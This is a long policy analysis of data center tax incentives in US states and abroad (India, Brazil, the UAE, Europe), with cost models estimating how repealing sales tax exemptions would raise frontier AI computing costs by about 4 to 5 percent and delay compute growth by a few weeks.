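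### How companies responded

In February the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said that the Senate's proposal would "effectively halt investment" in Virginia. STACK Americas, a data center developer, said that without the exemption it would not build a proposed $73 billion campus in Pittsylvania County, in rural southern Virginia. Officials in that region feared repeal because they hoped to attract projects that had become unpopular in Northern Virginia.

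STACK's warning is plausible, because the proposed site lacks the cluster of data centers that Northern Virginia already has. But STACK made the claim while lobbying to keep the exemption, and lawmakers kept it, so nobody knows whether the company would have followed through.

Some companies kept investing during the fight. Amazon bought land in Northern Virginia from George Washington University in March, while the Senate was still demanding repeal. In July, after the electricity tax took effect, Google was going ahead with plans for three campuses in Chesterfield County, according to Bearing Drift's *Virginia Today* (2026), a post on a political blog. Dominion's chief executive, Bob Blue, told investors in February that the utility expected data center growth to continue.

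Lucas predicted that companies would keep building in Virginia even if they had to pay the sales tax. Amazon's land purchases and Google's plans don't test that prediction. Amazon may have bought the land because it expected the exemption to survive, as it did, and land is a small part of a data center's cost. Google still gets the exemption and pays only the smaller electricity tax. Both projects may also have been planned long before the dispute.

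The other states provide better tests in principle, because companies there did lose tax breaks. But the changes were only months old by December 2026. A data center that opened that autumn had usually chosen its site and ordered equipment well before the cuts, so its opening is almost no evidence of their effect. Announcements respond faster, but companies announce many projects that they never build. It is also hard to separate the effects of the cuts from those of local opposition, electricity shortages and growing demand for AI.

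The temporary pauses also make it harder to tell why a project is delayed. A company that delays a project in Ohio may be waiting for the exemption to return, moving the project to another state, or waiting for electricity. These explanations have very different consequences, but all three would look the same in a count of construction starts. Researchers would need to follow individual projects, including any replacement site and its opening date, to tell them apart.

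Washington may give the earliest useful evidence, because its cut applies to purchases that existing data centers make regularly. Operators there can pay the tax, keep their servers longer, or install new servers in another state. Tax records could show whether purchases in Washington fall, but not whether operators are installing servers in other states instead.

So far, there is no good evidence on whether the 2026 cuts moved or stopped data centers. A company that lost its tax break in Ohio or Maine could still get one in more than 30 other states, including Virginia and Texas.

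## How do countries compete to host data centers?

If every US state withdrew its tax breaks at once, companies could still build their data centers in another country. National governments can offer more than states can. They can waive income tax and import duties, invest public money, direct government-owned utilities, and negotiate for chips whose export the United States controls.

Data centers made up more than a fifth of the value of new foreign-owned projects worldwide in 2025, according to UN figures cited in *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), a paper from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau. The United States still hosted about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing that year, and the European Union less than 5 percent, according to *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins,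 Tawil and Winter-Levy.

### India's tax holiday

India's main offer removes a legal risk. Foreign companies feared that using a data center in India might one day lead the country to tax their worldwide income, according to *Tax relief for foreign firms using local data centres*, a Reuters report in GDN Online. In its February 2026 budget, the government promised not to tax what foreign cloud companies earn from customers abroad through Indian data centers. The exemption runs until the 2046–47 tax year.

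The foreign company buys computing from an Indian company that runs the data center, and must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller. India still taxes the profits of both Indian companies. If the data center company is a subsidiary of the foreign one, it can declare a profit equal to 15 percent of its costs, which the tax authorities accept without a detailed check. A subsidiary with costs of $100 million would declare a profit of $15 million and pay about $3.8 million in tax, at India's rate of roughly 25 percent. The parent would owe India nothing on its sales to customers in other countries.

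At first the Indian government had to name each eligible company and approve each data center. An amendment dropped both conditions and extended the exemption to data centers that the Indian operator leases, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026). The amendment became law on August 17 (The New Indian Express, *Amendment to Taxation Act, Payment and Settlement Systems Act get President's assent*, 2026). Companies may still be unsure how much of their income the exemption covers, a question that Vasudevan, Bhardwaj and Manaktala, tax lawyers at an Indian firm, raised in May in *Rewiring digital nexus* (2026).

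Indian states also compete with one another for data centers. Gujarat offers capital subsidies, help with power tariffs and incentives that last 20 years, according to India Briefing's *Gujarat Launches Data Center Policy 2026-2029 to Attract Hyperscale Investments* (2026).

India had about 1,280 megawatts of data center capacity in early 2026. The Press Information Bureau counted nearly $70 billion of investment under way and another $90 billion announced. It published those figures two weeks after the budget speech, so the tax holiday can't have prompted most of the investment unless companies had expected it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have committed a combined $80.5 billion, and developers have bought land for more than 10.5 gigawatts, eight times the existing capacity, according to ANI's *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026). Much of that could take years to build. The data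 center company Colt opened a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

### Brazil's tax break for equipment

Brazil's scheme, Redata, is closer to a US state's sales tax exemption because it lowers the price of servers. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed it into law on September 15, 2026. It suspends import duty and three other federal taxes on servers and network equipment, and the suspension can become a permanent exemption once a company has kept its commitments, according to *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil*, a report by the news agency of the Câmara dos Deputados, Brazil's lower house. The import duty relief covers only equipment that Brazil doesn't make.

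Brazil asks for different things in return than US states, which mostly want investment and jobs. A company must:

- get all its electricity from renewable or low-emission sources;
- use no more than 0.05 liters of water per kilowatt-hour;
- invest 2 percent of the value of its tax-free equipment in Brazilian research and development;
- supply at least 10 percent of the new computing capacity to the Brazilian market, or spend a further 10 percent of the equipment's value on research instead.

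Companies in the poorer north, northeast and center-west can meet slightly lower targets for research spending and domestic supply.

As of November 24, no data center could use Brazil's data center tax break, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's data center tax break is stuck in Brasília* (2026). The government first had to issue a decree, and President Lula had not decided whether natural gas would qualify as a power source. The lower house had required "clean or renewable" energy. The Senate changed this to "renewable or low-emission" and deleted the definition of low-emission, which left room for gas, according to *Redata* (2026), a briefing by the law firm BMA. The energy minister supports including gas.

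Three of the four tax suspensions in Brazil's REDATA scheme expire on December 31, 2026, and only the import duty relief lasts five years, according to EconoTimes' *Brazil Sets Dec. 31, 2026, Cutoff for Three REDATA Tax Suspensions* (2026). *Nota Cetad/Coest nº 013* (2026), from Brazil's tax authority, Receita Federal, puts the scheme's cost in 2026 at 440 million reais a month. The three expiring suspensions account for 360 million of that, about 82 percent. From 2027 the scheme would cost about 1 billion reais a year, all of it from the import duty relief.

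The loss to companies may be smaller than those figures, because the authority's estimate leaves out a coming tax reform. In 2027 Brazil starts replacing some of these taxes with a value-added tax that gives businesses credit for the tax on their purchases.

One of the largest projects in Brazil is a planned 300-megawatt data center at Pecém, in the northeastern state of Ceará. In September 2026, federal prosecutors and public defenders sued to block its opening until the developer completes a full environmental study and the Anacé, an Indigenous people, can give or refuse consent, according to Santos Filho's *The Error of Generalizing Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts* (2026). The tax break would not resolve that dispute.

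### Power, capital and chips in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates can offer cheap energy, government money and speed. A large AI data center there typically takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the government's control of utilities, which officials can direct to serve AI projects first. The UAE has also created MGX, a $100 billion fund for AI investment (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*, 2026).

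The UAE can't import the most advanced American chips without a US license, so it also had to negotiate with the US government. In May 2025 the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In return, the UAE promised to invest in US data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. That November the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42, an Emirati AI company.

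Cheap construction helps China little without advanced chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data center, excluding servers, costs about $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States. But the same power could run 2,154 of Nvidia's server racks or only 520 of Huawei's, so the American site would do nearly twice as much computing for AI training. With Nvidia's older H200 chips, which the United States has agreed to let China buy, a Chinese site could reach about 91 percent of the American one's computing power, but its hardware would cost an estimated $13.8 billion instead of $5.6 billion. ChinaTalk concludes that the H200 would bring China close to the United States in computing per dollar, but its figures don't support that.

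War has made the Gulf less attractive for data centers. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. The next month Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening Stargate UAE, OpenAI's $30 billion project, then still under construction.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model of data center returns ranked the UAE first among ten countries, without counting the war. By one estimate, the cost of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. A six-month delay, with somewhat higher building and insurance costs, would put the UAE about 1.7 percent behind the United States, and a year's delay with still higher costs would drop it to sixth. These scenarios are largely guesses, because reliable data on the war's effects is scarce.

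### Prepared sites and public money in Europe

European governments have focused on finding land and power. France has identified sites where companies can start building large AI data centers quickly, and named 35 of them at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. It also has plans for gigawatt-scale data centers, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues think these will at best match what the leading companies had built years earlier.

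The United Kingdom began designating AI Growth Zones in 2025, promising faster planning decisions and grid connections. It later offered cheaper electricity to zones in Scotland and northern England, where the grid can't always carry all the wind power south. A typical UK project still takes about 34 months after approval. Connecting to the grid takes roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere, though some companies avoid the wait by generating their own power.

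The EU wants to use public and private money to build a handful of very large computing centers called AI Gigafactories. The European Commission received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest in June 2025, but a year later it had delayed its formal call for proposals and nobody had started building. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 of them by December.

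### What the US government offers

The US federal government lets companies deduct the whole cost of servers from their taxable profit in the first year. Otherwise, companies would usually spread the deductions over six tax years. A 2025 law made the first-year deduction permanent.

On $1 billion of servers, deductions save a company $210 million at the 21 percent federal tax rate, whether it takes them all in the first year (an immediate write-off) or spreads them over several years. If the company values money a year from now at 8 percent less than money today, the slower deductions are worth about $184 million. The immediate write-off is therefore worth about $26 million more, or 2.6 percent of the price of the servers. A 6 percent sales tax on the same servers would cost $60 million. The write-off helps only companies with enough profit to deduct from.

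Equipment used mainly abroad doesn't qualify, so the write-off gives companies a small reason to choose the United States over another country.

Tariffs counteract tax breaks by raising the cost of data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 20 percent tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan would cost a 100-megawatt US data center $172 million over its life if buyers bore 60 percent of the tariff. That is nearly three times their $61 million estimate for the cost of losing the write-off. A 5 percent tariff would cost $43 million. In January 2026 the US government put a 25 percent tariff on some advanced chips but exempted those imported for US data centers.

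No US federal law limits the tax breaks that states can offer. A July 2025 executive order added faster permits, federal land, and financial support such as loans and grants for projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 would temporarily ban new AI data centers, a much stronger measure than ending their tax breaks.

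### What limits the bidding

The EU's state aid rules forbid member governments to use public funds to favor selected companies in ways that distort competition and trade between members, unless the European Commission approves the aid or an exemption applies. Tennessee's $558 million package for Volkswagen, worth more than half of the planned investment, would probably have exceeded the EU's limits on aid to poorer regions.

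The company bears much of the risk if a government's tax break violates EU state aid rules. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in taxes from Apple, and the EU's highest court upheld the order in 2024. In Virginia, by contrast, lawmakers are debating whether they can end agreements that promise tax breaks for decades.

In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a global minimum tax, under which multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million would pay at least 15 percent income tax on their profits in each country. If a group pays less in one country, that country or others can collect the difference. Not every country has adopted the rules.

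The effect of either set of rules depends on the form of the offer.

| Offer to a data center | State aid under EU rules? | Does the minimum tax reduce its value? |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax holiday | Yes, if only some companies get it | Yes |
| Sales tax or import duty exemption | Usually, if only data centers get it | No, because it isn't an income tax |
| Immediate write-off of equipment | No, if all companies can use it | Mostly no, because it only delays tax |
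| Cash grant | Yes | Slightly, because it counts as income |
| Faster permits or grid connection | Usually no | No |

Even an income tax holiday keeps part of its benefit for a data center, because the minimum tax exempts some profit based on a company's buildings, equipment and payroll. For buildings and equipment, the exempt amount will eventually be 5 percent of their value. If a data center company with $10 billion of these assets earns $800 million and pays no income tax, the rules exempt $500 million and tax the other $300 million at 15 percent, for a tax of $45 million. The exemption shrinks as the servers lose value.

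The global minimum tax is meant to discourage tax breaks like India's holiday for foreign cloud companies. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google have American parent companies, and in January 2026 governments agreed to exempt such groups from minimum taxes that other countries charge on profits earned outside their borders. A host country can still charge its own 15 percent minimum on profits earned within its borders, as the UAE has done since 2025. The United States taxes its companies' foreign income at a lower rate than domestic income and gives credit for much of the foreign tax they pay. Some of the tax India gives up may therefore go to the US Treasury instead of the companies.

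### Security reasons for hosting

Governments also want data centers because they worry about relying on other countries for AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country can't stockpile AI services, so a foreign supplier could cut it off in a crisis. A military that trains and runs its models at home keeps control of the models and the data. Hosting also gives a government more say over safety rules, and something to tax if AI moves income from workers to companies. Santos Filho makes a similar case for Brazil, adding that local computing makes it easier to keep personal data in the country.

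A data center that Microsoft owns in Kenya is largely under foreign control. Kenya's government can tax, inspect and regulate it, but depends on foreign companies for chips and updated models. A country that wants secure computing for its military therefore has a reason to pay for capacity it controls. That reason justifies tax breaks for foreign companies only if the country gets access to the computing in return.

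Phillips-Robins and colleagues also want democracies to host most of the world's AI computing, because they think authoritarian governments would use AI for repression and hide dangerous failures. They want the United States to build more with its allies than with Gulf monarchies. Their argument is about where data centers go, and they say they aren't calling for a faster buildout overall.

### Should governments offer speed or money?

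Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to remove delays and to avoid spending public money on an industry that is already profitable. Chips and servers make up about 80 percent of a data center's upfront cost and sell for similar prices everywhere. Cheaper land or labor therefore makes little difference, and a subsidy has to be very large to affect where a company builds. In their model, a year's delay costs a company more than losing typical state tax breaks. A government that can speed up approval can also ask for something in return, such as clean power or investment in the grid.

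In one model, the time from approval to running chips ranges from about two years in the UAE and the United States to 40 months in South Korea and 42 in Germany. India would rise from fifth place to second if it built a year faster. The model is based mainly on public data and a hypothetical 100-megawatt site, which is smaller than the sites used for frontier training. Its timelines leave out land purchases and planning before approval, so the total difference between countries could be larger or smaller.

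Governments in slower countries can argue that they can't speed up the power supply at will. A typical power line between Indian states takes 30 to 36 months to complete, not counting delays from land disputes. One major South Korean line is eight years behind schedule. Companies can save a year or more by generating their own power from gas, but GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, is sold out through 2028. The UAE's advantage comes from a degree of government control over utilities that a democracy may not want. Governments in slower countries can still offer tax breaks while they wait for the grid to improve.

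In Brazil, though, the tax break itself has been delayed. The government first introduced Redata as a temporary measure in 2025, but it lapsed because Congress never voted on it. More than a year later, companies still can't use the replacement.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that 5 percent more revenue would raise a data center's value by about 8.5 percent, more than twice the UAE's 3.5 percent advantage over the United States in their model. A country with many paying customers, or with rules that keep some data at home, may therefore also attract data centers even if construction is slow and its tax breaks are smaller than another country's.

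## How much would losing the tax breaks add to the cost of training a frontier model?

If every US state ended its sales tax exemption for data centers, a large AI site would cost its owner about 4 to 5 percent more a year. The increase depends mainly on the tax rate and on how much of the site's cost is servers. Companies that develop AI models also have other costs, such as staff, so their total costs would rise by less, probably 2 to 3 percent.

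### What a one-gigawatt data center costs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that a typical US data center with 1 gigawatt of IT power, owned and run by a hyperscaler, costs about $8.5 billion a year. The estimate assumes no sales tax because most states exempt the equipment, so adding the tax shows roughly what the exemption is worth.

The yearly cost combines running costs with a share of the money spent up front. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front spending at $38 billion and the running costs at $0.9 billion a year. To add the two together, Epoch multiplies the up-front spending by a capital recovery factor. This is the yearly payment that would pay off one dollar of spending, with interest, over the life of whatever the dollar bought:

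factor = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders expect, and n is the asset's life in years. With a 7 percent return and a five-year life, the factor is 0.24, so $1 billion of servers costs $240 million a year. With a 12-year life, the factor is 0.13. Epoch uses 0.24 for servers and network equipment and 0.13 for buildings.

These figures also imply how much the equipment costs. If x is the spending on servers and network equipment, in billions of dollars, then:

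0.24x + 0.13(38 − x) + 0.9 = 8.5

This gives x ≈ 24 and leaves about $14 billion for the building and its power and cooling systems. The table divides the yearly cost using these amounts, Epoch's estimate that servers are 60 percent of the total, and Epoch's assumptions about electricity.

| Part of the site | Up-front cost | Yearly cost | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $21 billion | $5.1 billion | 60% |
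| Network equipment | $3 billion | $0.7 billion | 8% |
| Building, power and cooling systems | $14 billion | $1.8 billion | 21% |
| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, land, property tax and water | – | $0.3 billion | 4% |

Servers and network equipment make up 68 percent of the yearly cost. Hardware was only 36 percent of the average project in CBRE's 2015 figures, though the two studies measure costs differently.

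### Adding the sales tax

A company that buys $24 billion of equipment pays $1.44 billion in tax at purchase if the sales tax is 6 percent. Multiplying by 0.24 converts that to about $346 million a year, or 4.1 percent of the $8.5 billion yearly cost. Multiplying the tax rate by the equipment's share of the yearly cost (6 percent of 68 percent) gives the same answer.

Estimates of equipment costs vary widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $30 billion for the computing hardware in a gigawatt of capacity and $14 billion for everything else. The Information's *Data Center Costs Set to Rise*, a 2026 news report, gives $40 billion and $19 billion. The $19 billion includes on-site power plants, which Epoch's model of a typical site leaves out. The next table applies Epoch's recovery factors and running costs to all three estimates.

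| Equipment cost per gigawatt | One-time tax at 6% | Rise in yearly cost at 5% tax | At 6% | At 7% | At 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 billion | $1.4 billion | 3.4% | 4.1% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| $30 billion | $1.8 billion | 3.6% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| $40 billion | $2.4 billion | 3.7% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 5.9% |

The percentage barely changes between the first row and the last because the estimates with more expensive servers also have more expensive buildings. The tax rate affects it much more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that chips and servers make up about 80 percent of up-front cost, compared with 64 percent in Epoch's model. At 80 percent, a 6 percent tax would raise the yearly cost by about 4.8 percent.

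The tax adds more to the cost when servers are replaced sooner, because the company has to buy taxed equipment more often. Epoch estimates that its model site would cost about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. The rest of the site costs about $2.7 billion a year in either case, so equipment would make up 79 percent of the total with three-year servers and 61 percent with seven-year ones. A 6 percent tax on the equipment would add 4.8 percent to the site's annual cost in the first case and 3.7 percent in the second.

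The calculation so far includes only the tax on computing equipment. In states such as Virginia, a full repeal would also make power and cooling equipment taxable. If that equipment accounts for half of the $14 billion spent on the rest of the site, the tax on it would be $420 million up front. Because the equipment lasts longer than servers, the tax spread over its life comes to only about $55 million a year, or 0.6 percent.

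### Electricity and property tax

Some sites would also lose a state sales tax exemption on electricity. Epoch assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that servers run at 71 percent of capacity on average, and that cooling and other overhead add 14 percent to electricity use. On those assumptions, the site would use about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, at a cost of $590 million. A 6 percent sales tax would add about $35 million a year.

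Virginia's new electricity tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, a compromise adopted instead of repealing the tax break, would cost the same site $78 million a year before any refund under the state's cap. That is 0.9 percent of the yearly cost and less than a quarter of what a 6 percent sales tax on the servers would add.

Property tax is harder to estimate because rates and discounts differ from county to county. Tax Foundation (2025) found that property taxes on equipment make up more than 20 percent of data centers' total tax burden across 12 jurisdictions. Epoch's model already includes some property tax, reduced to allow for abatements. Epoch calls that allowance uncertain because public information about many deals is incomplete.

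The Georgia projects that Justice and Shepherd studied allow a rough estimate. A typical complex among them would owe about 1.47 percent of its value each year before tax breaks, and the breaks cut that by about 17 percent. If the servers at Epoch's site are worth half their purchase price on average, because their taxable value falls as they age, the site would be worth about $26 billion and owe $383 million a year before tax breaks. Losing Georgia's 17 percent discount would cost it $66 million a year.

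Some places offer much larger discounts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers*, Texas sites can get 50 or 75 percent off for 10 years, and Nevada offers up to 75 percent off for as long as 20 years. At Georgia's tax rate, losing a 75 percent discount would cost the site $287 million a year, nearly as much as the sales tax on its servers.

| Tax break lost | Extra cost per year | Share of yearly cost |
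|---|---|---|
| Sales tax exemption for servers and network equipment | $346 million | 4.1% |
| Sales tax exemption for power and cooling equipment | $55 million | 0.6% |
| Sales tax exemption for electricity | $35 million | 0.4% |
| Property tax abatement | $66 million to $287 million | 0.8% to 3.4% |
| All of them | $502 million to $723 million | 5.9% to 8.5% |

Few sites get all of these tax breaks, and the 2026 cuts were mostly to sales tax exemptions. The Information reports that local governments can still grant property tax abatements after a state ends its exemption. The first two rows, which add up to 4.7 percent, are therefore the best estimate of the effect of a typical repeal.

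### The income tax deduction

A company can deduct the sales tax from its taxable profit, because the tax is part of the price of the equipment. If it writes off the servers in the first year, a $1.44 billion sales tax lowers its federal income tax by 21 percent of that amount, or about $300 million. The net cost is about $1.14 billion.

Deducting the sales tax from taxable income reduces its dollar cost but hardly changes the percentage it adds. The company also deducts the servers, electricity and wages, so those costs shrink in the same proportion, and the sales tax still adds about 4 percent to the total. Comparing the sales tax after its deduction with the other costs before theirs would give 3.2 percent, which understates the effect.

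A young AI developer that owned its data centers might not earn enough profit to use the deduction for years.

### Why the press figure is higher

The Information reported that repealing the sales tax exemptions could add 7 percent or more to equipment costs. The 7 percent is the sales tax rate in an example state. At that rate, the tax on $40 billion of equipment would be $2.8 billion, and the article puts the total bill at roughly $43 billion.

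The estimate is reasonable for equipment alone. But the site also costs $19 billion for land, buildings and power, for a total of $59 billion, so the up-front cost of the whole site would rise 4.7 percent. The headline of TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions* left out the word "equipment" and put the possible rise in costs at upwards of 7 percent. At the roughly 6 percent rate that Ohio and Illinois charge, the up-front cost would rise about 4.1 percent, based on The Information's figures.

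### How much of a developer's budget is computing

A state tax on servers doesn't change what an AI developer pays for staff, offices or marketing, so its effect depends on how much the developer spends on computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development, which includes training, and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. Together, these two made up 70 percent of its spending.

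Epoch made similar estimates for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Computing took 57 to 70 percent of spending at the three companies, according to Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), which summarizes Epoch's data. If computing cost 4.1 percent more, such a company's total costs would rise by 2.3 to 2.9 percent. A US sales tax wouldn't apply to servers in China, so the Chinese companies are included only to show how developers divide their budgets.

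Anthropic's IPO filing gives more recent figures. Its computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the computing went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A 4.1 percent increase in that cost would have added about $365 million over those six months, or 2.2 percent of revenue.

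Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure has since grown to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year at that pace, according to You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A 4.1 percent increase would add about $1.6 billion a year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and the same increase would cost it about $2 billion.

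These figures are upper limits, because they apply only if all of a developer's computing is in places that have lost the exemption and data center owners pass on the whole tax. If a quarter of the computing were in such places, the average cost would rise by only about 1 percent. Much of the computing is also rented, and the rent includes the owner's profit. If the rent is 50 percent above the owner's cost, the same tax adds only 2.7 percent to the rent. Chip makers could also absorb part of the tax by lowering their prices.

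A developer that owns its data centers would pay the tax directly. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers and spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If the full $567 billion of computing cost 4.1 percent more, Anthropic would pay about $23 billion extra over the life of its plans.

### What one training run costs

Developers rarely publish the cost of a single training run. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* quotes a figure of $5.576 million from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, for its V3 model. DeepSeek assumed that its Nvidia H800 chips rented for $2 an hour, which works out at about 2.8 million chip-hours. The figure left out much of the cost of developing the model and is tiny compared with what the leading US developers now spend. A 4.1 percent rise in the rent would have added about $230,000.

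In Epoch's model, a 1-gigawatt site costs its owner $8.5 billion a year, so a much larger run that used the whole site for 100 days would cost roughly $2.3 billion. A 6 percent sales tax on the servers would add about $95 million. A developer that rented the site would pay more for the run.

A run of that size is realistic for the leading developers. In November 2025, Epoch projected in its hub of large data centers that, if trends continued, the largest training run two years later could use computing equal to about 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch expected xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the most powerful data center of 2026, to have the equivalent of 1.4 million. The projected run would need nearly two such sites, or a newer and larger one.

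The cost of making a model includes both the final training run and the many experiments developers run to decide how to train it. Spending on research computing covers both. The tax raises the price of each by the same percentage, so the split between them doesn't change the percentage increase in the total cost. However, a developer that has to cut spending could protect the final run by doing fewer experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track how developers allocate their computing, which would make such choices easier to see.

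### How many weeks of growth the tax is worth

A 4 to 5 percent increase can also be compared with the growth of AI computing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026).

Suppose developers have a fixed amount of money to spend on computing at any given time. If computing costs 4 percent more, they buy about 4 percent less of it. Capacity is then about 4 percent lower at every date than it would have been, and it reaches each level slightly later. With a price rise of x and yearly growth by a factor of g, the delay is:

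weeks = 52 × ln(1 + x) / ln(g)

For g = 2.5, the delay is 2.2 weeks if x = 0.04 and 2.8 weeks if x = 0.05. These are original estimates, not Epoch's figures. The table repeats the calculation for other measures of growth that Epoch tracks. The two records in it are for the largest single data center. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten.

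| What is growing | Growth per year | Weeks equal to a 4% rise | Weeks equal to a 5% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Record computing capacity at one site | 3.3-fold | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3-fold | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | 2.2 | 2.8 |
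| Record power capacity at one site | 2.3-fold | 2.5 | 3.1 |

All the results are between one and just over three weeks. Even losing every tax break would raise a site's costs by 5.9 to 8.5 percent, which is equivalent to three to five weeks of growth at the 2.5-fold rate.

Servers already installed would not owe the tax, so the full effect would take some time to appear, but not very long. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so more than 60 percent of it was less than a year old. Agreements that protect companies' future purchases would slow the effect much more than the installed servers would.

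The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the tax lowers the amount of computing without slowing its growth. If the tax reduced yearly growth from 2.5-fold to 2.4-fold, capacity would fall further behind each year, by about 2.4 weeks after one year and more than seven weeks after three. This could happen if higher costs made lenders less willing to finance data centers, or if companies canceled projects that had been barely worth building.

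Some evidence supports that concern. Epoch projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies that have to borrow to keep building are more exposed to higher costs. The Information reported that rising costs, including the cost of meeting grid regulators' demands, had already affected the terms of some data center loans.

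But *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026), a study of Anthropic's expansion, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. Customers also want far more computing than they can get. Demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold, according to estimates summarized in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Developers with unmet demand have good reason to pay the tax and buy as much computing as they otherwise would, which would make the delay shorter than two weeks. If shortages of power or chips already limit how much they can build, the tax might cause no delay.

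Frontier training could also continue at full scale even if total computing capacity fell. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI held only about 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on computing is growing faster than the supply of chips, so their share is probably already rising. If losing the tax breaks made computing scarcer, they could outbid other users, and the reduction might fall mostly on companies that use AI chips for purposes other than frontier training.

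## Would withdrawing the tax breaks change when frontier data centers are built?

Withdrawing the tax breaks would probably delay frontier data centers by a few weeks at most, and might not delay them at all. In 2026 the companies that build them are short of electricity and equipment, and a tax on servers would not worsen either shortage. The tax would matter more if those shortages eased or if the companies ran short of cash. A ban on construction would slow building far more than the loss of a tax break.

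### How much delay a tax break is worth

A company may have to choose between a site with tax breaks and a site that opens sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the dollar value of both advantages with the model behind their Carnegie Endowment (2026) paper. The model covers a new 100-megawatt AI data center that a hyperscaler funds with its own cash. Each Nvidia GB200 chip initially rents for $10 an hour and is in use 70 percent of the time. Rents fall as newer chips appear, and the company replaces its chips every four years.

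Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical US site is worth about $10 billion. They add up twelve years of revenue and subtract the cost of construction, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes. They then add the site's value at the end of that period, which they set at eight times its average yearly operating earnings, and discount later money by 6 percent a year after inflation. They average the results for a site that waits for the grid and one that runs its own gas generators until the grid connection is ready.

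| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening 12 months late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opening 6 months late | $353 million |
| Losing typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| Opening 3 months late | $178 million |
| Losing the federal first-year write-off | $61 million |

The state tax breaks are worth slightly less than the cost of a six-month delay. A company would therefore choose a site that opened five months later if that site had the tax breaks and the faster one didn't. Spreading the cost of a one-year delay evenly over twelve months gives a break-even delay of about seven and a half months. The estimates differ because the model discounts money by whole years. A delay that pushes the purchase of chips into the next year makes the chips look cheaper, so the second six months of delay appear to cost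 only $190 million. Six to seven months is a fair estimate for this site.

Most of the cost of a delay is interest. At a 6 percent annual discount rate, $10 billion is worth about $570 million less if it arrives a year late, which is close to the model's figure. A company that discounted at 12 percent would lose about $1.1 billion, and would accept less than four months of delay to keep the tax breaks.

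Frontier developers probably value time more than the model assumes. The model prices computing at its rental value, even when the owner uses the chips itself, so it leaves out whatever a developer gains by training a better AI model before its rivals do.

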